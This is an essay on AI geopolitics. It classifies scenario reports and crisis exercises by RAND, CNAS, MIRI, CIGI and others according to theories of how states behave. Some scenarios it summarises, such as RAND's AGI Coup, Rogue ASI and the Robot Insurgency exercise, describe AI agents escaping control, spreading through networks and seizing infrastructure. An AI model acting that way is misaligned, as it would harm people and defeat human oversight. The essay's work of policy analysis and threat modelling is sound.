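In AI 2040, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI system pick up new abilities while it works. The technique could be very valuable, but it would undermine safety tests, which are done before a model's release. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain, threaten and yell, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. In general, the Consortium bans whatever a majority of countries, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe.

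1a3orn objects that countries usually sign agreements to avoid this kind of contest. The World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes, for example, is supposed to produce different results than raw power would. Two governments that could each cripple the other's economy would want to know how they would settle a dispute before either did so. 1a3orn compares going without an agreed procedure to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Adding one may also be hard, since any procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

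Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better design. Even without one, he argued, research transparency and the threat of destruction would be a big improvement on the present. 1a3orn answered that the lack of rules could stop governments from signing. Leaders would be accepting a definite danger to their economies to avoid an uncertain one from AI. China might also trigger the destruction for its own advantage if it came to depend on chips less than the United States did. As with MAIM, governments would have no clear signal to act on, only the opinions of experts who often disagree.

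1a3orn is probably right that the lack of rules would put governments off. Keohane and Martin would agree, since they think states need institutions partly to choose among possible bargains. But the World Trade Organization (WTO) also shows the limits of rules. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, too few members remained to hear new cases. A great power could presumably do the same to a court for AI.

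1a3orn also doubts that China would want the deal. Its AI models are perhaps eight months behind American ones, but it leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else, so its leaders may see no need for such an invasive agreement. Kokotajlo accepted that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but said the United States would then have more, because the country that is falling behind gains more from a deal. If only the country that is behind wants a deal, however, the two may never want one at the same time, so Plan A depends on both governments fearing something besides each other.

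### Relative power and domestic politics

Kokotajlo thinks that even when Americans are winning, they fear that AI systems might escape control, that a president or company chief who commanded superintelligence could become a dictator, and that rivals who expected to lose everything might start a war. He argues that anyone who takes even one of these dangers seriously has a reason to support Plan A.

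Friedman replies that a shared danger does not settle who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects military sites. To attract China, Plan A offers access to American algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. But a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Chinese leaders might also understand the risks and still prefer a weaker AI industry that the Communist Party controls. Monitoring can detect violations, but it does not give a government a reason to stay in the deal as the balance of power changes.

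Kokotajlo treats the exact terms as negotiable. If Americans find the deal too generous, their government can ask for more chips or some other concession. Bargaining may settle a disagreement over terms, but it will not help if the smallest lead Washington would accept is larger than the largest Beijing would tolerate. None of the team's evidence shows whether this is the case.

Friedman also criticises compute destruction because data centres in Mongolia and Canada, unlike the nuclear forces that kept the peace in the Cold War, could not survive a surprise attack. In a crisis or a false alarm, each government might feel pressure to act before it lost the chance. Jervis's framework supports this concern, since whoever struck first would have an advantage. The code-controlled chips would reduce the problem if destroying a rival's chips always meant losing one's own and neither side could find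 a way around the codes.

Plan A also requires each government to do things that its own political system makes hard. The US president has to direct private companies, reorganise their data centres and commit the country for a decade, although Congress controls spending, courts protect property and the Senate must approve formal treaties. China has to open sensitive research to outsiders and accept limits on the Party's discretion. In Friedman's view, the plan gives each country both Chinese command over industry and American openness. He would begin with smaller steps such as crisis hotlines, limited inspections and shared tests for specific dangers, backed by laws that could survive a change of government.

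Kokotajlo has since moved partway towards this. He told 80,000 Hours that he sympathised with a critique by Richard Ngo, and that AI 2040 had conceded too much to the view that the United States cannot regulate AI until China does. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. A government that had already restricted its own companies would make a more believable offer. He also argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies copy many American ideas. He suggested that companies use about 80 per cent of their computing power for serving customers and 20 per cent for research and training, instead of splitting it roughly in half.

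The revised order weakens one of the scenario's geopolitical assumptions, that the leading country cannot restrain itself unless its rival does too. A deal would still be needed later, because if China caught up, it could keep advancing without copying American ideas.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

Eight months before AI 2040 came out, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a stricter plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe AI applications. The coalition would delay superintelligence until researchers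 could develop it safely, potentially for decades, so the proposal is closer to Plan S than to Plan A.

Like Larsen and colleagues, Scher and colleagues assume that the two governments will not trust each other, and they rely heavily on verification. But they write their plan as a legal agreement, with draft text and stages leading up to it. Such formal language can supply the rules that 1a3orn found missing from Plan A.

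*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* shows what such rules might look like. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute. Under Article IV, anyone may train an AI system with fewer than 10²² arithmetic operations, far fewer than leading models need. A government that discovers a training run above the permitted limits must halt it and report it to an international agency, and the run can resume only with the agency's approval. The agency can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles if two-thirds of its executive council agree.

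These rules and AI 2040 differ most in what happens when governments cannot agree. Article IV forbids a large training run unless enough council members vote to allow it, so a deadlock prevents the run. In AI 2040, a practice that China's regulators have approved continues unless other governments can stop it through bargaining or threats.

1a3orn's doubt about finding a procedure that suits both the United States and China applies to the voting rule. If they were the only voters, a two-thirds majority would require both, so each would have a veto. With more voters, either could be outvoted, and 1a3orn expects China to object to that possibility. The draft treaty's preamble bases the treaty's stability on the ability to verify compliance. Both the preamble and the voting rule support an institutionalist label. A realist would ask what the agency could do if a great power lost a vote and ignored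 it.

A longer agreement would also have more time to fail. If a halt were as fragile as Friedman's 48 per cent implies for Plan A, its chance of lasting 30 years without collapse or serious damage would be 0.52³, or about 14 per cent. A halt might be less fragile, because governments would have fewer decisions to argue about. Larsen and colleagues grant that inexperienced regulators would also be less likely to get its simpler rules wrong.

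## What do the scenario reports of RAND, CNAS and other policy institutes assume?

AI 2040, by Larsen and colleagues, recommends a single plan. Researchers at policy institutes more often describe several futures and ask officials to prepare for all of them. The best evidence of what these researchers believe about states is the questions they use to generate the futures and the futures they leave out.

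The labels below, like the earlier ones, come from a single coder.

### RAND's eight futures

The RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight ways AGI could change world politics. It draws on assumption-based planning, a method RAND researchers set out in 1993. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on, then look for signposts, which are events that would show an assumption is failing. Pavel and colleagues adapted this method to scenarios by discussing what would have to be true for each one to happen. They chose scenarios for the size of their effects rather than their probability.

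Pavel and colleagues showed an early set of scenarios to experts in 26 interviews and then rewrote the scenarios. The experts included AI researchers, writers on geopolitics and former policymakers. Pavel and colleagues warn that the results may give too much weight to technical matters because most of the experts specialised in AI.

The interviewees repeatedly raised the question of how centralised AGI development would be. Expensive chips and strict export controls would limit it to a few governments and companies, while stolen or freely published models would spread it widely. The report's grid therefore has one row for futures in which several actors develop AGI and another for futures in which one actor leads. Its four columns show whether AGI empowers the United States, empowers its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development stops. In the table below, several actors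 develop AGI in the first four futures and one actor leads in the last four.

| Future | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The United States and its allies adopt AGI quickly and deny their rivals chips and data | Realist towards rivals, institutionalist among allies |
| Cold War 2 | The United States and China reach rough parity and keep racing | Defensive realist, then institutionalist |
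| The Wild Frontier | Cheap AGI spreads to companies, criminals and many governments | None of the three |
| The Corked Bottle | An accident leads to a treaty, which both powers evade | Institutionalist, then defensive realist |
| The New '90s | The United States gains a lead of more than a year and keeps it | Realist, type unclear |
| Authoritarian Advantage | AGI strengthens China, while unrest at home weakens the United States | None of the three |
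| The AGI Coup | AI systems escape control and become the dominant power | None of the three |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | China fears permanent decline and risks war over Taiwan | Defensive realist |

The theories about states explain little in the three futures labeled "none of the three". In two of them, power passes from governments to private groups or AI systems. In Authoritarian Advantage, the outcome depends on what AGI does for dictators. Subordinates often tell a dictator what he wants to hear, and a truthful AI adviser could solve that problem. Constructivism does not appear in the set, because China and the United States never come to see each other differently.

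Pavel and colleagues describe the first row of their grid as "multiple actors tightly race to develop AGI". This defines decentralised development as a race, so the grid leaves out cases where several countries build AGI without racing each other.

### Cold War 2, The New '90s and The Corked Bottle

AGI is expensive in Cold War 2, so only large companies and states can build it. Neither the United States nor China feels able to let the other gain an advantage. Each tries to deny the other research and resources, but they end up with roughly equal systems. They compete to make other countries dependent on their AI, and they deploy autonomous drones, ships and submarines around Taiwan and in the South China Sea, where an accident could start a war.

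That fear drives events in this future, so I label it mainly defensive realist. Its secondary label comes from the remedies that Pavel and colleagues mention. They do not recommend a policy for this future, but they write that more openness about AGI development could reduce misunderstandings and that unofficial talks between experts could help. Waltz thought a world with two great powers was relatively stable. The danger in Cold War 2 comes largely from weapons whose decisions are hard for anyone to interpret, so a reader could accept Waltz's theory and still find the story plausible.

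In The New '90s, American companies build AGI in close partnership with their government. AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so Washington takes direct control instead of letting the technology spread. Other countries are more than a year behind in creating AGI and several years behind in using it, and the United States decides who gets access.

Pavel and colleagues use the advantage of attack only to explain why Washington centralises development. China barely responds in their scenario. Jervis's framework would predict a stronger response, because a technology that favours attack should make the weaker country more afraid. The scenario lists as an assumption that America's adversaries are too weak to challenge it.

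In Mushroom Cloud Computing, American chip controls again hold China back and the American lead grows, but this time China's leaders conclude that they must act before the gap becomes permanent. Pavel and colleagues compare them to the Japanese leaders who attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 under American economic pressure. The New '90s and Mushroom Cloud Computing differ mainly in whether the country that is falling behind accepts its position, and a theory of states should explain why it does or doesn't.

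An exploratory set can reasonably include both answers, but officials also need to know what would lead to one rather than the other. The discussion of Mushroom Cloud Computing helpfully suggests that nuclear weapons and trade might make China more cautious than Japan was, and that Chinese leaders' beliefs about AGI might matter more than what AGI can do.

The Corked Bottle begins with an AI malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. The United States and China sign a treaty that restricts AGI development and lets international monitors into their data centres, but both evade it. The treaty still slows their programmes considerably and keeps AGI away from terrorists, but verification is patchy and each government watches the other for suspicious scientific breakthroughs.

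The two labels fit this future almost equally well, and the choice depends on whether the governments would stop cheating if inspectors could see everything. Pavel and colleagues partly blame weak monitoring, which suggests that the governments would stop. But they also write that fear of falling behind leads both countries to put national security before the treaty, so better monitoring might not be enough. The institutionalist label comes first because the treaty restrains both sides and their suspicion grows where monitoring fails.

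Pavel and colleagues compare this future to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which both superpowers kept developing other weapons. The treaty achieved more than this comparison suggests. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, with inspectors on site, and the treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. A scenario that followed this precedent closely would include an AI treaty that worked for decades before it failed.

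### The future that disappeared

The early scenarios that Pavel and colleagues showed their interviewees were instead organised around whether governance would succeed. Two came under the heading "Governance Wins". In The Corked Bottle, the world halts AGI because the risks are too great. In New Renaissance, AGI development continues under effective controls and leads to an age of discovery.

The columns in the final report show who gains power. The report omits New Renaissance, and The Corked Bottle now describes a treaty that both powers evade. No agreement between rivals works as intended in any of the eight futures.

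Many of the interviewees doubted that global governance of AGI was feasible, which may explain the change. But others favoured a single international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. Pavel and colleagues also say that they chose futures for their impact and deliberately included unlikely ones. By that standard, a joint laboratory and a lasting treaty deserve a place at least as much as a coup by AI systems does, and their omission is the report's clearest geopolitical assumption.

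The report states in its conclusion that governance depends on trust between major powers and on institutions that can monitor compliance. But its example is the coalition of democracies, which succeeds by excluding China and Russia.

### What does it mean to judge futures by American power?

The first two columns of RAND's grid measure relative gains. AGI "empowers the United States" if American power rises relative to other countries'. The Cold War 2 scenario is in the column for futures that empower America's adversaries, even though China only catches up with the United States.

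Suppose, with invented figures, that American power stands at 100 and Chinese power at 80. If AGI triples both, to 300 and 240, their ratio stays the same. If both instead reach 300, each country is at least three times as powerful as before, but this falls under gains for America's adversaries in the grid. Pavel and colleagues considered a fifth column for futures in which both powers gain in proportion, but decided to cover these in the first two columns, reasoning that one side usually gains more.

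A realist would find this way of scoring outcomes natural, but an institutionalist might use it too if writing for the same readers, American policymakers who want to know how AGI will affect the United States. The choice is therefore better evidence of the report's intended readers than of how Pavel and colleagues expect states to behave.

The choice of columns still affects what those readers will notice. A treaty that made both countries safer without changing their relative power would look like no gain. Countries other than the United States and its adversaries have no column, so a future could count as a success if it were excellent for the United States but terrible for most of the world.

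It also affects the advice. Pavel and colleagues conclude that investment in American leadership is a "foundational strategy" because it helps in several of the favourable futures. But in the Mushroom Cloud Computing scenario, American leadership frightens China. They acknowledge there that governments must balance competition against stability, but in their conclusion they don't say how large a lead would be safe.

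### Other views within RAND

RAND also runs a Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which began in December 2023 to study how the US government should respond to AGI. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Mitre and Predd, describes the initiative as "fueled by debate and disagreement". It focuses explicitly on the US but does not commit its researchers to a theory of how states behave.

A RAND paper from August 2025 is much more hopeful about China than the eight futures are. According to RAND's newsletter *Reducing AI Risks* (2025), which quotes it, the paper argues that some cooperation would probably leave both countries better placed to avoid bad outcomes, and warns that miscalculation could cause a war that neither wants. It says cooperation will not arise by itself, so the two governments should begin careful diplomacy at once. The paper's main label is institutionalist, because self-interested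 rivals cooperate for mutual benefit. Its secondary label is defensive realist, because the danger comes from two frightened governments misreading each other.

Frelinger and Mueller seek safety without relying on an agreement, and their reasoning is close to Jervis's version of defensive realism. They think much of the danger comes from the belief that the first country with AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their "AGI Rideout" strategy would develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons and make the American AI industry harder to disrupt. If the United States could survive being second, its leaders would have less reason to race recklessly or strike first.

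Washington could begin the Rideout strategy without Beijing's consent, but China might see American resilience as preparation for aggression, much as Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to see protected data centres.

RAND's documents vary in their assumptions, so giving them all the same label would misclassify many of them. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to examine when shared risks could make cooperation possible. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), which RAND helped to commission, includes contributions on whether the race itself is the greatest danger.

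### CNAS on diplomacy and theft

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, published Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* in August 2026. Stokes supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how the United States and China might each gain or lose power as a result. The report does not forecast when AGI will arrive.

He identifies five mechanisms:

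- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the information that people around the world receive
- new military capabilities
- AI systems that act against their developers' intentions or escape control on a large scale
- political effects that follow from all this

Stokes argues that none of these would automatically make the country with AGI dominant. The country would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and it would sometimes fail. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects a lead of a year or more to be decisive in war. Stokes also doubts that China is making an all-out effort to build AGI. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI researchers as it does those in Silicon Valley, and may never do so.

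The report then follows the rivalry through four phases. In the first, both countries pursue AGI. In the second, one is about to get it. In the third, only one has it, and in the fourth, both do. Defensive realists would worry most about the second phase, when the country that is behind may think it has a last chance to act. But Stokes warns that if AGI arrives gradually or unseen, the phases could blur together, and neither government may know which one it is in.

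His recommendations include diplomatic channels with China that have AGI on the agenda. He also wants the United States to keep its technology from helping Chinese AI, to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. (Other groups have run exercises of this kind, with people playing the two governments.)

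In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal an American AI system because China is behind. Stokes advises Americans to prepare to steal Chinese systems if China takes the lead. A structural realist would expect this symmetry, since in that theory a country's behaviour depends on its position and not on its form of government.

Stealing China's AGI would be useful only if the United States had time to copy it before China could exploit its lead. Stopping China beforehand makes more sense if the United States would not have that time. Stokes does not have to choose between these beliefs about technology, because a government that is unsure which is right can prepare for both.

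Diplomacy can also coexist with espionage, as it did throughout the Cold War, but it is harder to combine with the plan to intervene. If Chinese leaders learned that Americans were rehearsing ways to stop their AGI programme, they would have a reason to hide it, and diplomats would then have less to discuss. CNAS accepts that rivalry and coordination will remain in "constant tension" and advises policymakers to manage the tension rather than choose a side.

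The report's main label is realist. The type of realism is unclear because a United States that wanted only security and one that wanted dominance could both follow this advice. The secondary label is institutionalist because of the diplomatic channels. The report's summary does not address what would make an agreement hold, so the code for that question is "unclear". Stokes also wants the United States to offer other countries AGI systems that are compatible with democracy, which adds a small liberal element.

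### Eight worlds and two kinds of China

Sullivan and Feldman's *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) seems at first to leave China's intentions open. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman is a law student who built AI systems for the US government. They describe eight possible worlds, based on three questions with two possible answers each. The questions are whether AI will reach superintelligence or progress unevenly and eventually level off, whether rivals will find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI or concentrating on using and imitating what others invent.

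| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | Is China racing? | What the United States faces | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | An arms race in which any deal would be fragile | Realist, type unclear |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Sole leadership, and a chance to build a democratic order | Realist, then liberal |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Rapid spread, with a shared interest in keeping AI from terrorists | Defensive realist, then institutionalist |
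| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | A brief lead, which it could use to block others or to strengthen its defences | Realist, type unclear |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | A long contest over innovation and markets | Realist, type unclear |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | A comfortable lead that it shares with partners | Liberal |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | A contest to spread its systems abroad | Realist, type unclear |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | A milder contest over markets, like the one over 5G | Unclear |

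China competes in all eight worlds. Sullivan and Feldman expect that when China is not racing, it will copy American breakthroughs and sell cheap versions around the world. They write that if the United States reached superintelligence first in World 2, China would probably start racing "overnight". The essay therefore lets China's strategy and its view of the technology vary, but assumes that China wants much the same things whether or not it races.

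This affects the odds of each world. Suppose a planner gives superintelligence a 50 per cent chance. If China is as likely to race as not, whatever happens, Worlds 2 and 4, which have superintelligence but no Chinese race for it, have a combined chance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent. If China would race in nine cases out of ten once superintelligence looked possible, that chance falls to 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how a realist assumption can enter a framework that seems neutral. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that China's decision will depend partly on the answers to their other two questions, but they do not work out how unlikely this could make some of the worlds.

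The three questions leave out America's intentions. The framework is a tool for American officials, so it sensibly treats China's conduct as uncertain and America's as a choice. But the essay also defines success in advance: the United States should strengthen its security, prosperity and democratic values, and "sustain and extend" its advantages over China. A planner in Beijing might well begin by asking whether the United States wants security or dominance. Sullivan and Feldman come close to this question in World 2, where they expect other countries to doubt that Washington would use its power responsibly.

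These scenarios take agreements more seriously than those of Pavel and colleagues. In World 1, both countries fear losing control of superintelligence and might agree to slow down while safety work catches up. The agreement would be fragile because the two sides distrust each other, verification is difficult and either could gain a lot by cheating. In World 3, the danger from terrorists and rogue states might make an agreement more viable. An institutionalist would accept most of this reasoning, since the chance of cooperation depends on what the two countries could gain and what they can verify.

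Other American writers give governance more prominence. For their Council on Foreign Relations survey, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal asked foreign policy experts to place their forecasts among four worlds that differ in AI capabilities and governance. Their framework includes international rules from the start, whereas Sullivan and Feldman introduce them only as a possible response.

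### Scenarios from Canada and Europe

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to discuss what AI could mean for national security. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota published an account of the workshop, *AI National Security Scenarios*, in 2026.

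They combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers, which gave 30 scenarios. They selected five, mostly extreme ones that they thought governments had neglected:

- **AI Stall:** progress stops, but today's AI still transforms the economy as people adopt it.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI advances quickly without reaching AGI, and people gradually hand over their decisions to it.
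- **Hypercompetition:** two or more actors control superintelligences, which could lead to an extremely fast and destructive war.
- **Hyperpower:** one actor controls the only superintelligence and could become a global tyrant.
- **Rogue ASI:** nobody controls superintelligence, which threatens humanity's survival.

Hyperpower and RAND's New '90s describe nearly the same distribution of power. In the RAND report, Pavel and colleagues consider it a success if the United States leads, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider it dangerous whoever leads. They call for safeguards against any single country controlling AI. They include Hyperpower because some companies and governments are aiming for it, although they think people are very unlikely to control superintelligence if it arrives soon.

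The report proposes international cooperation for all three scenarios that involve superintelligence. It recommends arms control agreements among the leading AI powers and a ban on AGI and superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. It also suggests considering rules for predictable sabotage and retaliation, an idea close to that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Its main label is institutionalist and its secondary label is defensive realist.

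The case for cooperation rests largely on ruling out the alternatives. Rivalry could end in war, a single winner could become a tyrant, and uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, so governments need to cooperate. This is a good argument that cooperation would be desirable, but it does not show that the United States and China would agree to it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recognise that the two countries may refuse, and in that case want other governments to lay the foundations for agreements that the leading powers could join later.

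The Centre for Future Generations, a European research institute, uses longer narratives. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios that differ in how fast AI advances and how few developers control it. Each has a year-by-year story and more than one ending. In The Plateau, AI progress slows and talk of an arms race fades because defence analysts no longer expect AI to give either side a decisive advantage. The American and Chinese governments change their view of the technology but remain rivals.

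Big AI describes a threat that the American reports mostly ignore. Three American companies come to control about 85 per cent of the world market for advanced AI. In one ending, the European Union tries to tighten its data protection rules and the companies warn that they may leave. The EU gives way after months of talks because European businesses depend on them so heavily. The companies then use the same threat against American states. The right label is "none of the three", since private companies coerce governments and the American government plays little part.

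In RAND's coalition of democracies, European and American regulators work together on common rules and keep AGI from the coalition's rivals. Big AI presents a similar dependence on American technology as a weakness. Both accounts could be true of the same alliance at different times, but RAND's mentions only in passing that disagreements among allies could break up the alliance.

Özcan and colleagues' Diplomacy scenario resembles The Corked Bottle even more closely, because in both an AI incident frightens governments into cooperating. Diplomacy begins when safety tests on an American model reveal hidden dangers. The United States and Britain lead work on common standards, a second incident in 2027 increases public pressure, and governments plan a global monitoring agency. The scenario has two possible endings by 2032. In Licensed Utopia, an international licensing system keeps AI safe but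 lets a few companies dominate the market. In Unstable Pause, trust breaks down and AI safety becomes another source of great-power rivalry.

Diplomacy's main label is institutionalist, because common standards and monitoring sustain the effort. Its secondary label is liberal, because public opinion pushes governments to act. RAND's treaty scenario has only one ending, in which both powers cheat. Özcan and colleagues also allow for failure, but they describe a version that succeeds as well.

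| Report | When one country or a few companies lead | What other countries do |
|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | Good for the United States if it is the leader | Allies help to keep chips from rivals |
| Sullivan and Feldman | An opportunity for the United States, though others would be uneasy | Partners join an American-led system |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | A danger, whoever leads | They prepare agreements for the leading powers to join |
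| Özcan and colleagues | Companies can coerce governments | Europe gives way to the companies; Britain helps to write safety rules |

The Canadian and European writers are more worried about concentrated power and give smaller countries a larger role. Realist theory could explain this. A country that cannot win a race has an interest in rules that restrain the winner, so a Canadian writer could recommend a treaty without believing that great powers will keep it.

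The writers' jobs may matter as much as their nationality. Cass-Beggs directs an initiative that CIGI set up to advance international governance of AI, so its support for cooperation is unsurprising. Americans wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty proposals and most of AI 2040. European writers can also expect rivalry. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published on RAND's website with contributions from Özcan and Juijn, warns that AGI could intensify competition and coercion among nations. A better test of nationality's influence would compare writers with the same task, such as American and Canadian defence officials given the same opening scenario.

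## What do players do in AI crisis exercises?

The researchers at RAND, CNAS and the other institutes decided what each government in their scenarios would do. In an exercise, people playing governments or companies make those decisions. Many of them are officials or AI specialists, so their choices might show how such people would act in a real crisis. But the designers decide a good deal before the exercise starts.

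### How a theory gets into an exercise

Suppose two groups of officials hear that a rival country is six months from superintelligence. The first group can choose sabotage, sanctions or faster research. The second can also choose mutual inspections, and another team plays the rival and can answer offers. If the first group chooses sabotage, this shows only that its members prefer it to two other ways of competing. The same choice by the second group, made after the rival has offered inspections, is much better evidence that its members distrust agreements.

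A coder should therefore apply the six questions to the rules before applying them to the players' choices. The roles determine who can act. Players can make an agreement only if someone represents the other side, and they can learn what makes it hold only if the exercise continues after they sign. Governments that see each other as enemies are unlikely to change their minds in a week, so a game that covers such a short period leaves almost no room for constructivism.

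### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND has run the largest published series, on its Infinite Potential platform. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions in about a year, which covered nine crisis scenarios and took more than 1,400 hours of players' time. At two hours a session, that averages about 13 players. RAND's page on the series, *"Day After" AGI Games*, now puts the total in the hundreds.

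In the usual format, the players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president on security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs the group on a crisis, and the players discuss courses of action prepared by their fictional staffs, then recommend one to the president. In a second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players advise the president again. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts later look for the questions that the players' decisions depended on.

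Nobody plays China, so players can recommend an offer to Beijing but never find out whether Beijing would accept it. They also never have to deal with a rival that arms because their actions frightened it. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and the facilitator asks players to assume that world politics has changed little. The exercises can therefore show what Americans would advise, but not whether two governments following such advice would go to war or sign a treaty.

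### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed the threshold to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

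The players often wanted to speed up American companies with capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also looked for ways to give them access to sensitive or even classified data. But they disagreed about China, which Predd and colleagues attribute to two beliefs about AI. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or accelerate America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an entente, an understanding between rivals.

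A belief in a lasting first-mover advantage made players favour a more aggressive response, even one that required the government to bypass its normal procedures. This belief also affected how seriously they took options that could make relations with China less stable. The hydrogen bomb advocates Jervis described reasoned in much the same way.

Countering China would be consistent with either offensive or defensive realism. The entente could be consistent with defensive realism or institutionalism, so without the players' reasons for expecting it to hold, its code is "unclear".

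The designers built the race into the scenario, so a player who shared Stokes's doubt that China is making an all-out effort to build AGI still had to advise the president on a Chinese crash programme. Players could question whether the programme would succeed, and they asked how believable the technical claims behind its timetable were.

### Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario that begins with a cyberattack in which attackers take over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's computer networks and have begun to take over factories, and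 their goals are unknown.

While the culprit was unknown, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They saw that they could not combine these responses, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. So they looked for steps that would be useful no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered.

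Once they knew that the attacker was an AI, players in all four runs said that cooperation with other countries, including China, was vital. They suggested preparing a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI before any such crisis. Eleven months after the report appeared, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

The players still did not trust China, and they asked for ways to deter it and other states from exploiting the crisis while the United States was distracted. They also wanted to attack the AI, with ideas ranging from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

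The players' recommendations show how they would respond to different facts, but reveal rather little about their theory of states. Someone classifying the players by their recommendations would call them realists when they suspected China and institutionalists when they suspected an AI. The players could have held the same beliefs about states in both cases, because a selfish government fights a rival that attacks it and works with the same rival against a danger to both.

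The designers had also made cooperation unusually attractive. Smith and colleagues explain that they chose to "lean into" the risk of losing control of AI because its effects could be so large. In the second turn, the AI threatens every country and no country controls it, so players don't have much reason to avoid cooperating over relative gains or fear of cheating. If China had owned the AI and lost control of it, or if one country's networks had been much safer than the other's, players would have had more to disagree about.

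### Viral Uplift and the economic games

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, Viral Uplift, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped create, causing a pandemic. Meanwhile, several states and other groups race to acquire biological weapons of the same kind.

The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted to monitor the spread of these weapons and strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence. They debated which acts should trigger retaliation, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people and governments most likely to misuse them.

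The United States could begin all of this alone, but early warning of a pandemic works far better if other countries report outbreaks promptly. A realist who wanted national defences and an institutionalist who wanted governments to share information could therefore both favour the same priority. To tell the two apart, a coder would need to know whether the players expected rivals to report honestly, and what they would do if rivals did not.

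RAND has also run games in which the main danger is economic. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 of them, played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of a job faster than existing safety nets could handle. Their advice about unemployment is little evidence of how they think rival states behave, though they might have said a lot about China if the briefing had been about missiles.

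### What European officials did

RAND Europe ran the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country. Fifteen to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government had backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer let anyone download an equally capable model with few safeguards, so pressure on FlowGPT's makers was no longer enough.

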